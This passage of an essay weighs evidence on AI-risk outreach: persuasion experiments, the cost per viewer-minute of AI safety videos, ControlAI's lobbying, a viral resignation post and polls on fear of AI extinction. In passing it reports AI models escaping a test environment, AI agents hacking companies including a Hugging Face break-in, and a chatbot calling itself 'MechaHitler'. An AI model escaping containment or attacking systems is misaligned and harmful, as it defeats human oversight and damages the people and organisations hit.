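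The argument from expert opinion came last, which is awkward for a field that constantly quotes experts. A commenter offered a good explanation. The text described experts as putting substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction, but the median respondent had started at 11%, so a typical respondent who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate.

The most surprising result came from AI Impacts' first, small poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument. In that poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two formats within one poll, and the first poll had only 40 people, so the results only suggest that the counterarguments made the difference.

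This doesn't mean speakers should hide objections. Kestin raised objections at Harvard too, and estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer each one. In the poll, the objection came last, with no reply. Some opposing cases are also too weak to undermine a speaker's argument. In the summer of 2026, Engagious tested an optimistic script on its focus groups, promising better health, longer lives and endlessly patient AI tutors for children, and the participants didn't believe much of it. The next step, which another commenter on the poll proposed, is to follow each counterargument with a reply and see which way opinions move.

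Noah Wilson's pilot study, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, has the most impressive results but the weakest design. Wilson divided 100 Americans among four texts: expert warnings, an explanation of how AI can follow goals too literally, an analogy in which a child must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about gradual loss of control. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey, including reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

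Wilson didn't survey participants before they read the texts. He asked them afterward whether the reading had changed their views, which comes close to asking whether it had worked. They could answer that they were less concerned, that nothing had changed, or that they were more concerned, to one of three degrees. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, who by his own account had listened to him talk about AI risk for months. The story scored highest on both questions, but the differences between the texts could be due to chance. The pilot could help show whether a larger study was worth running, but it can't support Wilson's claim that public concern is "highly tractable".

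### What one exposure can do

Three of these studies measured participants' probability estimates both before and after, and the average rises were 1.3, 6.4 and 6.8 points. Politeness probably accounts for some of the two larger rises. The smallest came from arguments presented on a screen, without a speaker, film or story. A rise of 2 to 5 points immediately after a good article or talk seems a fair guess. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, which would leave a rise of 1 to 3 points some weeks later.

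An average like that can come from a few people changing their minds a great deal. If 5 people in 100 go from 10% to 60%, and the rest don't move, the average rises by 2.5 points. Those five would matter far more to an organisation looking for recruits than to a campaign.

People's initial estimates may matter more than how much arguments change them. Neel Nanda's modest case requires people to accept only a 1% risk. In 2023 the Americans and Dutch in Georgiadis's surveys already put the risk at 13.5% on average, before they had read anything, and half of AI Impacts' respondents said 11% or more. By these figures, most of the public already accepted Nanda's point, though people who truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction would presumably behave differently. The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons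 that included "under 1%" than when they had to produce a figure themselves. Raising someone's estimate from 11% to 14% may therefore change very little else about that person.

The older results may not hold in 2026. In 2023 an article about loss of control had to rely on forecasts and expert worry, whereas a speaker can now describe the Hugging Face break-in, which seemed to move the Engagious groups more than warnings had. But fewer people are new to the subject now, and members of the Harvard audience who already knew more changed their views less. These two effects work in opposite directions, and no study has measured both.

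### Whether tone matters

The clearest evidence on tone comes from the Oxford experiment. Fearful messages did more than hopeful ones to raise readers' sense of the danger and their support for a pause. They had no detectable advantage in winning support for a regulator, where readers also needed to believe that regulation would work. MIRI, which wants a halt, therefore has some reason to use frightening messages. A group that wants a testing agency should probably devote part of its message to how the agency would do its job.

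Vividness may matter more than mood. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2024 experiment in which people read stories about AI that harmed either one identified victim or a group. The choice of victim affected concern only through how vivid the story seemed. People found the stories about groups more vivid, which goes against the usual advice to tell the story of one person. But the readers rated vividness themselves, and someone who is already worried may find any such story more vivid, so concern could partly explain the vividness ratings.

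Smaller choices of wording seem to matter less. In Hou and colleagues' much larger samples, replacing human terms for AI with mechanical ones had almost no effect, while changing the subject to catastrophe had a considerable effect. This evidence suggests that campaigners with limited time to improve a leaflet would do better to find a better example than to change the adjectives.

This evidence doesn't settle the dispute over framing. The Oxford articles varied the mood of a message about catastrophe, but none opened with jobs, a failed safety test or future generations. The message ranking that put extinction last doesn't settle it either, because it measured preferences rather than beliefs.

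### A fair test of the rival framings

Social Change Lab's British trial, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes as preregistered, comes closest to comparing framings, but it compared different harms. Someone who signs its petition because data centres damage the environment may be no more worried about extinction than before. A trial of framings needs every version to make the same claim about the danger and differ only in how it argues for that claim.

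Such an experiment could give each participant one of six texts of similar length. Five would contain the same short paragraph, with a claim that AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, and a call for independent checks on the most powerful systems.

| Version | What surrounds the shared paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blunt | The danger to the reader and the reader's family |
| Visible harms | Lost jobs and chatbots that harm children, leading up to the paragraph |
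| Ordinary safety | A published test that an AI system failed, leading up to the paragraph |
| Movement-based | Future generations, and why this problem deserves more effort than others |
| Plain | Neutral facts about how companies build AI |
| Unrelated | An article on another technology, without the paragraph |

The plain version would show whether any framing works better than simply making the claim, and the unrelated version would measure how much answers change without any argument.

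Each framing needs several texts, because a single clumsy sentence could otherwise determine the result, as may have happened in the Oxford study. Each framing's supporters should write its texts. MIRI could write the blunt ones and the Seismic Foundation the ones about jobs and children, so that neither could complain that a rival had written a weak version. Someone with no stake in the outcome should analyse the data.

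To limit demand effects, the researchers could ask for people's views on AI a week before the reading, in a survey that also covers other subjects, and again a month after it, in a survey that seems unrelated. People should type in their own probability instead of picking a range. The researchers should also ask about a specific law, and offer a link to further reading and count how many people open it. The survey should also ask whether society should fund research to make AI safer. A reader of Georgiadis's results suggested this question, and disliked the idea of measuring success by how many more people have "a new nightmare to stress them out".

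The experiment would have to be large. If each framing raises the average estimate by only a few points, the differences between framings will be even smaller. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between two versions. They would need fewer if they compared people's answers with their own answers from the earlier survey. If the earlier answers predict the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), about 1,600 people per group would be enough, or 9,600 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

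The cost would be modest by the standards of the field. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents to a three-minute survey. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people. At those rates, 9,600 people would cost between $15,000 and $79,000, not counting the follow-up a month later.

Soares and Trippenbach would expect opposite results from such a test. Either could be right about the effect on belief and wrong about the effect on support for a law. The versions could also score within about a point of each other, in which case speakers could choose a framing on other grounds, such as which one they can present sincerely.

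## How many people outreach reaches, and at what cost

If a good talk or video raises each person's estimate of the danger by only a few percentage points, its total effect depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Cost matters too, because funding is limited. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* is one of the few public attempts to measure both reach and cost. In September 2025, Austin Chen, who works at Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch, who gives out grants through it, compared about ten channels, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities.

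### Counting viewer-minutes

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

> views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Multiplying a video's views by its length and the average share watched gives the total time people spent watching it. Some creators supplied this figure. For the others, Abramovitch collected views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched a third of each video on average. The remaining terms are matters of judgement.

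| Factor | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How much it matters to reach these viewers | 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, usually 1 to 10 for a channel |
| Fidelity | How well the video gets an important message across | 1 for an average Robert Miles video, 0.5 if two minutes are worth one of his |
| Alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the judge most wants to spread | 1 for that message, −1 for its opposite |

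("Alignment" here does not refer to the goals of AI systems.) Abramovitch then divided the total by the cost of the videos. For the cost, he counted unpaid work at a market salary and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors.

Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paid promotion of a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of someone's attention, or roughly 8 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10.

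Part of the gap between 8 and 150 exists because the figure for promotion isn't adjusted for quality. Promotion only works if someone has already paid to make a video, and people who didn't choose to watch it probably take in less. Comparing unadjusted minutes is cleaner, and 80,000 Hours has published enough data about its own channel to make that possible.

### Two videos from AI in Context

80,000 Hours launched the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video told the story of the *AI 2027* scenario. The second, three months later, was about Grok, an AI chatbot that had started calling itself "MechaHitler".

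| | "AI 2027" | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The "AI 2027" video cost $160,000 and was watched for 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes), or 525 minutes per dollar. 80,000 Hours reports a cost of $0.39 per hour watched for the second video, but its own totals give $0.42. It dates the view counts to December 2024, before the channel existed, so it must mean December 2025.

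Dividing hours by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both videos. "AI 2027" was more cost-effective because it got more than three times as many views. It had also been out longer, though by December both videos were getting far fewer views than at launch. The second video had passed three million views by March 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

Chen and Abramovitch put the cost of "AI 2027" at about $126,000 rather than $160,000. Both figures include roughly $50,000 of direct spending, so the difference is in the cost of staff time. 80,000 Hours later estimated that its staff had spent 450 hours on the video, which works out to about $244 an hour under the higher figure and about $167 under the lower one. At the lower cost, the video produced 667 minutes per dollar.

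The channel's luck matters more than either figure. Before launch, the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. At 50,000 views of the same average length, the video would have produced 3 minutes of viewing per dollar, which is worse than advertising. If a funder paid for ten such videos, and nine got 50,000 views while one did as well as "AI 2027", the ten together would produce about 55 minutes per dollar. That is still much better than advertising, but it's a tenth of the figure for the hit alone, and a funder who backs only one or two videos may never get a hit.

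### What the channel learned

80,000 Hours credits the videos' success to their topic, a strong opening, an emotional story and a cinematic look. It also credits the host, Aric Floyd, a former actor who knows the subject well. Each video took 9 to 11 weeks to make, and the script was the main bottleneck. The team rewrote both scripts until the last minute, which led to extra filming.

80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team made dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch. YouTube lets a channel show different versions to different viewers and keep the one that leads to the most watch time.

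People shared "AI 2027" more than the second video. About 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the second. Hank Green told his followers to watch the second video twice, but the team couldn't see any clear effect on its views.

The team admits that these lessons are guesses. Both videos had the same host and the same expensive look, so comparing them can't show whether the host or the look was necessary. The comparison is slightly more informative about topics. The video about a speculative near-future scenario did better than the one about a real failure that had been in the news, which goes against the advice to start with real events. But the scenario video also came out first, when the channel was new, and one video of each kind is very little evidence. The thumbnail tests are much better evidence because viewers were assigned thumbnails at random.

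### How judgement changes the ranking

Several creators disputed their scores. Chen and Abramovitch had scored Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips from interviews about AI at 18 per dollar. In the comments on the forum version of the analysis, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Trazzi said that their estimate of his watch time was ten times too low and that the clips had cost $8,000, not $24,000. With his figures, the score was 389 per dollar.

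Abramovitch accepted Trazzi's corrections to the data but not his lower cost. Trazzi had counted only the four weeks that a grant covered, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted thirteen weeks at the same rate, or $26,000, because he had also included unpaid time in other creators' costs. Trazzi then recalculated with the higher cost and got 160.

The 389 minutes per dollar can't already be adjusted for quality, although Trazzi first described it that way. At $8,000, it implies 3.1 million minutes. Abramovitch had rated the clips' overall quality at 0.1, so an adjusted score of 389 would have required 31 million minutes, and the clips had only about 4.2 million in total by then. The quality rating therefore still has to be applied. Multiplying 160 by Abramovitch's 0.1 gives 16, a poor result. Trazzi's own rating is about 1 (3 for audience × 0.45 for fidelity × 0.75 for message), which leaves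 the score at 160, as good as the better channels. He had first put fidelity at 0.9 but halved it, partly because a commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in.

Robert Miles sought an even larger correction, calculating that his score should be 12 to 15 times higher. Chen and Abramovitch had estimated that his videos cost $1 million and that people had watched them for 32 million minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that including his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, raised the total viewing time to as much as 144 million minutes. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid time.

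Miles had the highest rating for audience quality, 12, compared with 4 for the animated channel Rational Animations. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. But Abramovitch had met most of them at social events in San Francisco, where people interested in AI safety are easy to find. Trazzi thought people named Miles partly because he had been making such videos the longest.

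Another commenter, Michael Dickens, left out quality and ranked the channels by views per dollar. He also tried giving views and minutes equal weight.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
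| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |

AI in Context and AI Species do well whether or not a short view counts as much as a long one, so a donor can be fairly confident about them. The clips rank first if short and long views count equally and fifth if they don't. Even the stable results depend on when views are counted. "AI 2027" cost $126,000 to make and had about 4.5 million views in September, or 36 per dollar. By December it had nearly twice as many views, with no further spending on production.

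Dickens suspects that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, noted that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a longer one. Advertisers want sales, though, while a campaign may only want people to hear about the danger for the first time. One commenter argued that people who watch half an hour on AI risk have usually accepted the idea already, while a 45-second clip can reach someone new to it and lead TikTok to show them more.

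The formula also suits recruitment better than outreach to the general public. Chen and Abramovitch care most about viewers who might go into AI safety work, so a computing student counts for more than a retired nurse. They considered measuring audience quality by income, which would have made an average American count as much as about seven average people, but thought it too controversial. For a campaign for a new law, however, the nurse's vote matters as much as the student's. Such a campaign could set audience quality to 1 for every voter in the country concerned and 0 for everyone abroad, which would change the ranking again.

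The formula also has no separate term for accuracy, so a misleading video could score well if it held people's attention and the judge liked its message. One commenter objected that the "AI 2027" video left out important caveats, such as how much the scenario depends on its authors' intuitions.

### Minutes or actions

Trazzi's deeper objection is that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is action. Abramovitch had written that he ultimately wanted career changes, protests and letters to the government. Trazzi argued that, given those goals, the list should have started with Siliconversations, a channel that wasn't on it.

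In May 2025 Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The whole video was about getting viewers to email a politician with a tool that ControlAI had built. When the video had at most 80,000 views, viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI. It got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, based on conversations with both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails.

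He therefore proposed replacing minutes with the number of successful requests for action per view. Two videos aren't enough to show that a direct request always works better. People who follow a small channel may be unusually willing to help, and one person can send several emails. But these effects would have to be very strong to explain such a large difference. At the same rate per view, the Rational Animations video would have produced 35,000 emails.

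Trazzi admits that his measure can miss long-term effects, because a career change may take years and begin with a video that had no call to action. He also thinks it makes little sense to rank a technical podcast against a TikTok clip, since the podcast informs people who already work in the field and the clip introduces the subject. He would compare each creator with others who do the same job, and fund work at the stage where the fewest people move on to the next.

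At the end of 2025, the AI in Context team said that it had not settled on an end metric, so it didn't know how much impact it was having. It wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what. Its best attempt at measuring value was to estimate that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. By that estimate, "AI 2027" cost between about $0.34 and $34 for the equivalent of one reading hour. Even $34 compared well with some of 80,000 Hours' other programmes, but a hundredfold range doesn't help much in choosing between two good videos.

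### Books, films and newspapers

Viewer-minutes also allow a rough comparison with other formats. At 250 words a minute, the 60,000 words of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* take four hours to read. About 350,000 people would have to finish the book to match the time people spent watching the "AI 2027" video. Bestseller lists don't show how many people finished it, because they rank sales and many people never finish the books they buy.

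A book has other advantages. Readers pay for it, so it can cover its own costs. Abramovitch also planned to give reading more weight than watching, because reading takes more effort. Books also give other people something to discuss; 80,000 Hours, for example, was making its next video about this book in March 2026.

If a documentary such as *The AI Doc* (2026) ran for 100 minutes, about 840,000 people would have to watch all of it to match "AI 2027". A cheaper film can be good value with a smaller audience. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama, has had about 500,000 views, and Trazzi believes it cost less than $20,000. If people watched a third of it on average, that would be at least 225 minutes of viewing per dollar.

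The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory claimed a similar figure, 254 minutes per dollar, for getting articles into newspapers and magazines. He assumed that each person spent about one minute on a short article and two on a long one. He based the number of readers mainly on circulation, which includes people who receive the newspaper but don't read the article, whereas YouTube records when someone starts a video. He conceded that his estimate might be too high.

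### Campaigns that borrow an audience

ControlAI's own channel has had very little success. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that its videos had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. A sponsor reaches viewers who already trust the presenter, but it gives up some control over the wording. Any calculation of cost should include the fees the sponsor pays.

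Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts 14 videos made with outside creators between December 2024 and January 2026. In the same period, more than 30,000 people used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. The number of messages overstates how many people took part, since each person sent about five on average.

The group also meets politicians directly. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports that about three staff persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk in 16 months. Of the politicians they met who hadn't already given their support, nearly half signed. Emails were much less effective, with more than 10,000 from British subscribers leading to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

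lgonza belongs to a community that works with ControlAI, and declares the conflict of interest. The analysis compares the group with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. That depends on what counts as a parliamentarian. Of the 125, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and roughly half of the rest in the House of Lords, which leaves about 46 members of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 in a year. It also had a popular cause and the support of Boris Johnson, while hardly any politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started.

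In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI now claims more than 400 briefings of lawmakers in four countries. If each lasted an hour, that is 24,000 minutes, compared with 84 million minutes of video viewing. A minute with a lawmaker would have to be worth 3,500 minutes with an ordinary viewer for the totals to match. That ratio isn't absurd, since a British MP represents about 70,000 voters and can vote on a bill. Whether meetings or videos look better depends almost entirely on how much more a lawmaker's minute is judged to be worth.

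### The resignation post

Jacob Coxon's post of September 2026 reached more people than any of these projects and cost nothing to produce. It had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

X can count a view when someone only scrolls past a post, and it can count the same person more than once. If each view lasted three seconds, 150 million views would total 7.5 million minutes, less than a tenth of the time people spent on "AI 2027". If each lasted 30 seconds, the two totals would be nearly equal. News outlets also covered the post, so many people heard its claim without seeing it on X.

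Other researchers had said much the same to far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with Jan Leike, whose resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Sharma's warning came only seven months before Coxon's and from the same company, so the message and the employer can't explain the hundredfold difference in views between them.

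Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Most Americans had turned against new data centres by then, and OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment that summer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Luck may have played a part. Once a post is visible enough, people share it because others have, and whether it gets that far can depend on something as trivial as who saw it first. Lichtenberg points out that a false warning can spread this way as easily as a true one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

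Campaigners can't plan for any of this. Paying for a hundred posts like Sharma's wouldn't reliably produce one like Coxon's, and each would leave somebody without a job. But campaigners can prepare for the next post like Coxon's. Forlini criticised Coxon for not telling people what to do. A group with a short explanation and a specific request ready to publish could have responded the same day by telling some of those millions of readers what they could do.

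LaCasse (2026) relays a Semafor report in which unnamed sources said that three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, largely because of the resignation. Insiders have reasons to embellish the story of a bill's origins, but if these sources are right, reaching those three senators may have mattered more than the other 150 million views.

### Which of these used an effective altruism framing

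None of the outreach with the largest audiences relied on effective altruism. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The passage uses none of the movement's vocabulary, whatever his connections to it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the companies hear such warnings as a safety alarm, like one from Boeing's head of safety just before take-off. Yudkowsky and Soares also base their case on the danger to everyone alive.

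ControlAI is just as blunt. In the statement it asks British politicians to sign, it cites Nobel Prize winners and company leaders on extinction, then turns to national security and calls for binding regulation. It doesn't mention future generations or ask anyone to compare AI with other causes. ControlAI also refuses to support bans on data centres, because they don't address the risk of extinction, so little of its reach comes from the popular anger that the Seismic Foundation wants to use.

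AI in Context is a mixed case. Chana and Floyd announced the channel in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, saying it would cover the risks of transformative AI and what people could do about them, which any viewer can follow without knowing about effective altruism. Its video "AI 2027" leaves out the movement's philosophy but still does a little recruiting, because it ends by sending viewers to links that include the 80,000 Hours website, where some will find careers advice influenced by effective altruism.

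These figures don't prove that leaving out effective altruism attracted the audiences, because nobody released the same video with a longtermist script for comparison, and movement-based messaging usually aims at far fewer people. The movement's donors also provided some of the money. Of the roughly $4.4 million Rational Animations has spent, at least $2.8 million came from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund.

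## What the public believes, and whether concern becomes action

By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, whether or not this outreach had reached them. In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

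*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a survey released the same month, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves, so a speaker who talks only about AI escaping control is addressing the less common fear.

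In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Still, 30% is a lot of support for something close to MIRI's demand, though a pause for evaluation could end much sooner than the halt MIRI wants.

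Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five American surveys he compared. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, because opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel.

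People elsewhere are less gloomy. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal across 32 countries, and that the same people often feel both. Britain is an exception. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons say that products and services using AI make them nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% are excited. Campaigners who take a message from London or Washington to another country may find a fairly hopeful audience.

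### From 73% to 4%

The share of people who seem to fear extinction from AI depends greatly on the question asked. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), asked how likely extinction was. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick likely causes of extinction from a list.

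| What the pollster asked | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov, US, early 2026 |
| Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain, US voters, May–June 2026 |
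| Pick AI from a list among up to three likely causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov, US, August 2025 |
| Name AI, without a list, among three likely causes | 9% | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 |
| Pick AI from a list as the single likeliest cause | 4% | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 |

The polls differ in date, country and method, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the 59% and the 4% both describe Americans in 2023, and both can be right, because someone can want a global effort on AI and still expect nuclear war to kill everyone first. In the April poll, 42% of respondents expected nuclear war to do so.

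Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It therefore asked separately how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, and 72% said a little or not at all.

Setting a deadline in the question also lowers the share of people who call extinction from AI likely. In the April 2023 poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In an earlier YouGov poll that set no deadline, 44% called it very or somewhat likely.

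How a poll describes AI can affect the answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Its poll also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, so the description may account for only part of the gap.

The British figure is the most useful for outreach because it counts people who think of AI without being prompted. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 Britons to write down three likely causes of extinction, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that included AI in a list of causes, 17% chose it. Most people in that poll picked about two causes instead of three, which should have lowered every figure. Climate change did score lower than in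 the Rethink Priorities survey, but AI scored higher.

People may rarely think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may already worry about it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Reaching more people would help with the first problem. Having respected people voice this worry openly, which was the purpose of the CAIS statement, would help more with the second.

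Roser's warning about opt-in panels applies to the YouGov and Rethink Priorities figures, and it matters most for the small ones. A few careless answers in every hundred hardly change a result of 59% but could make up much of a result of 4%, even after the pollsters remove people who fail attention checks.

### Why people disagreed with the CAIS statement

In the original 2023 survey, 26% of Americans disagreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons. In that sample, 31% disagreed, and 36% of those who disagreed (about 11% of the whole sample) said other priorities were more important.

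Climate change came up often. Many people also objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one respondent said. Among people who disagreed, 43% of younger respondents mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older respondents.

Comparing AI to nuclear war therefore invites people to rank the two, and they usually rank AI lower. Some people who objected might still support action on AI. A speaker can avoid the ranking by saying that AI might kill everyone, without mentioning nuclear war.

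The next most common reason, at 23%, was that AI would not cause extinction. Several of these people still wanted careful monitoring or feared what governments would do with AI. Nearly as many (22%) said AI was not a threat yet. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text, and several seemed to think that a danger that doesn't exist yet needs no attention now. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations must start early, which a speaker can do without predicting when very powerful AI will arrive.

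About 9% said humans would stay in control, for example because AI only does what people program it to do or because someone could switch it off. Another 9% mentioned AI's benefits, and 5% thought it incapable of harm, often because it has no feelings. Only 3%, or about 1% of the whole sample, brought up science fiction. Respondents therefore rarely cited the resemblance to films that worries many advocates, although people may not always know why an idea strikes them as absurd.

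These answers date from 2023. Someone who trusted programmers to keep AI under control might answer differently after the Hugging Face break-in, and "not yet" is harder to defend now that AI agents are hacking companies. The objection about priorities has probably weakened least, because nothing AI has done since makes climate change or war less urgent.

### Worried voters with other priorities

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top political issue. According to Jain, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't put AI among their top two. So only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction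 likely, compared with about 5% of the rest. The comparison is rough because rounding could change both percentages.

Perhaps many of these voters don't hold the belief firmly. Someone who has never thought about the question can tell a pollster that extinction is likely and soon forget it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares it to abortion, where there was little sign in the polls of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, fears that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority.

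The 2023 data fit this explanation. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more in daily life, and that this expectation correlated with worry more strongly than belief in extinction did. It suggests that losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and easier to do something about. The result could also arise because a general question about harm covers every kind of worry.

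The Argument ran its poll in late May and early June 2026, before the summer's hacking incidents and the warnings from company leaders in September, so the 6% may well have risen since. The Seismic Foundation had also found AI low on people's lists in 2025, so the pattern isn't limited to one poll.

Worried voters also had no obvious party to support. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

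Few people have taken even easy forms of action. The roughly 30,000 who used ControlAI's tools to write to lawmakers are about one in 10,000 adults in Britain and the United States. Yet more than a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed a real petition. Signing is easier than writing to a politician, and these people had just read about harm from AI. But they were also given a specific request, which most worried people have probably never received. That is encouraging for campaigners, because asking more people to act is easier than making people more afraid.

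### Data centres, bills and jobs

Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October 2026 data centres had become prominent in major midterm election races. Polls suggest that support for them depends heavily on electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. At least 14 in every 100 respondents changed their answer over $5, whereas someone who opposed data centres for fear of extinction would have opposed them whatever their effect on bills. In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

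Texas Scorecard (2026) reports much stronger opposition in a March Quinnipiac poll, where 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Opponents' main reasons were again electricity costs (72%) and water (64%). The two polls probably offered different answer options, so neither figure reliably predicts how a particular town would vote.

A petition against a data centre, like the one in Pennsylvania, is therefore very weak evidence that people fear catastrophe. It opposes a particular building, and residents may sign it because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone or because they dislike the noise. If the town rejects the data centre, the company can build elsewhere.

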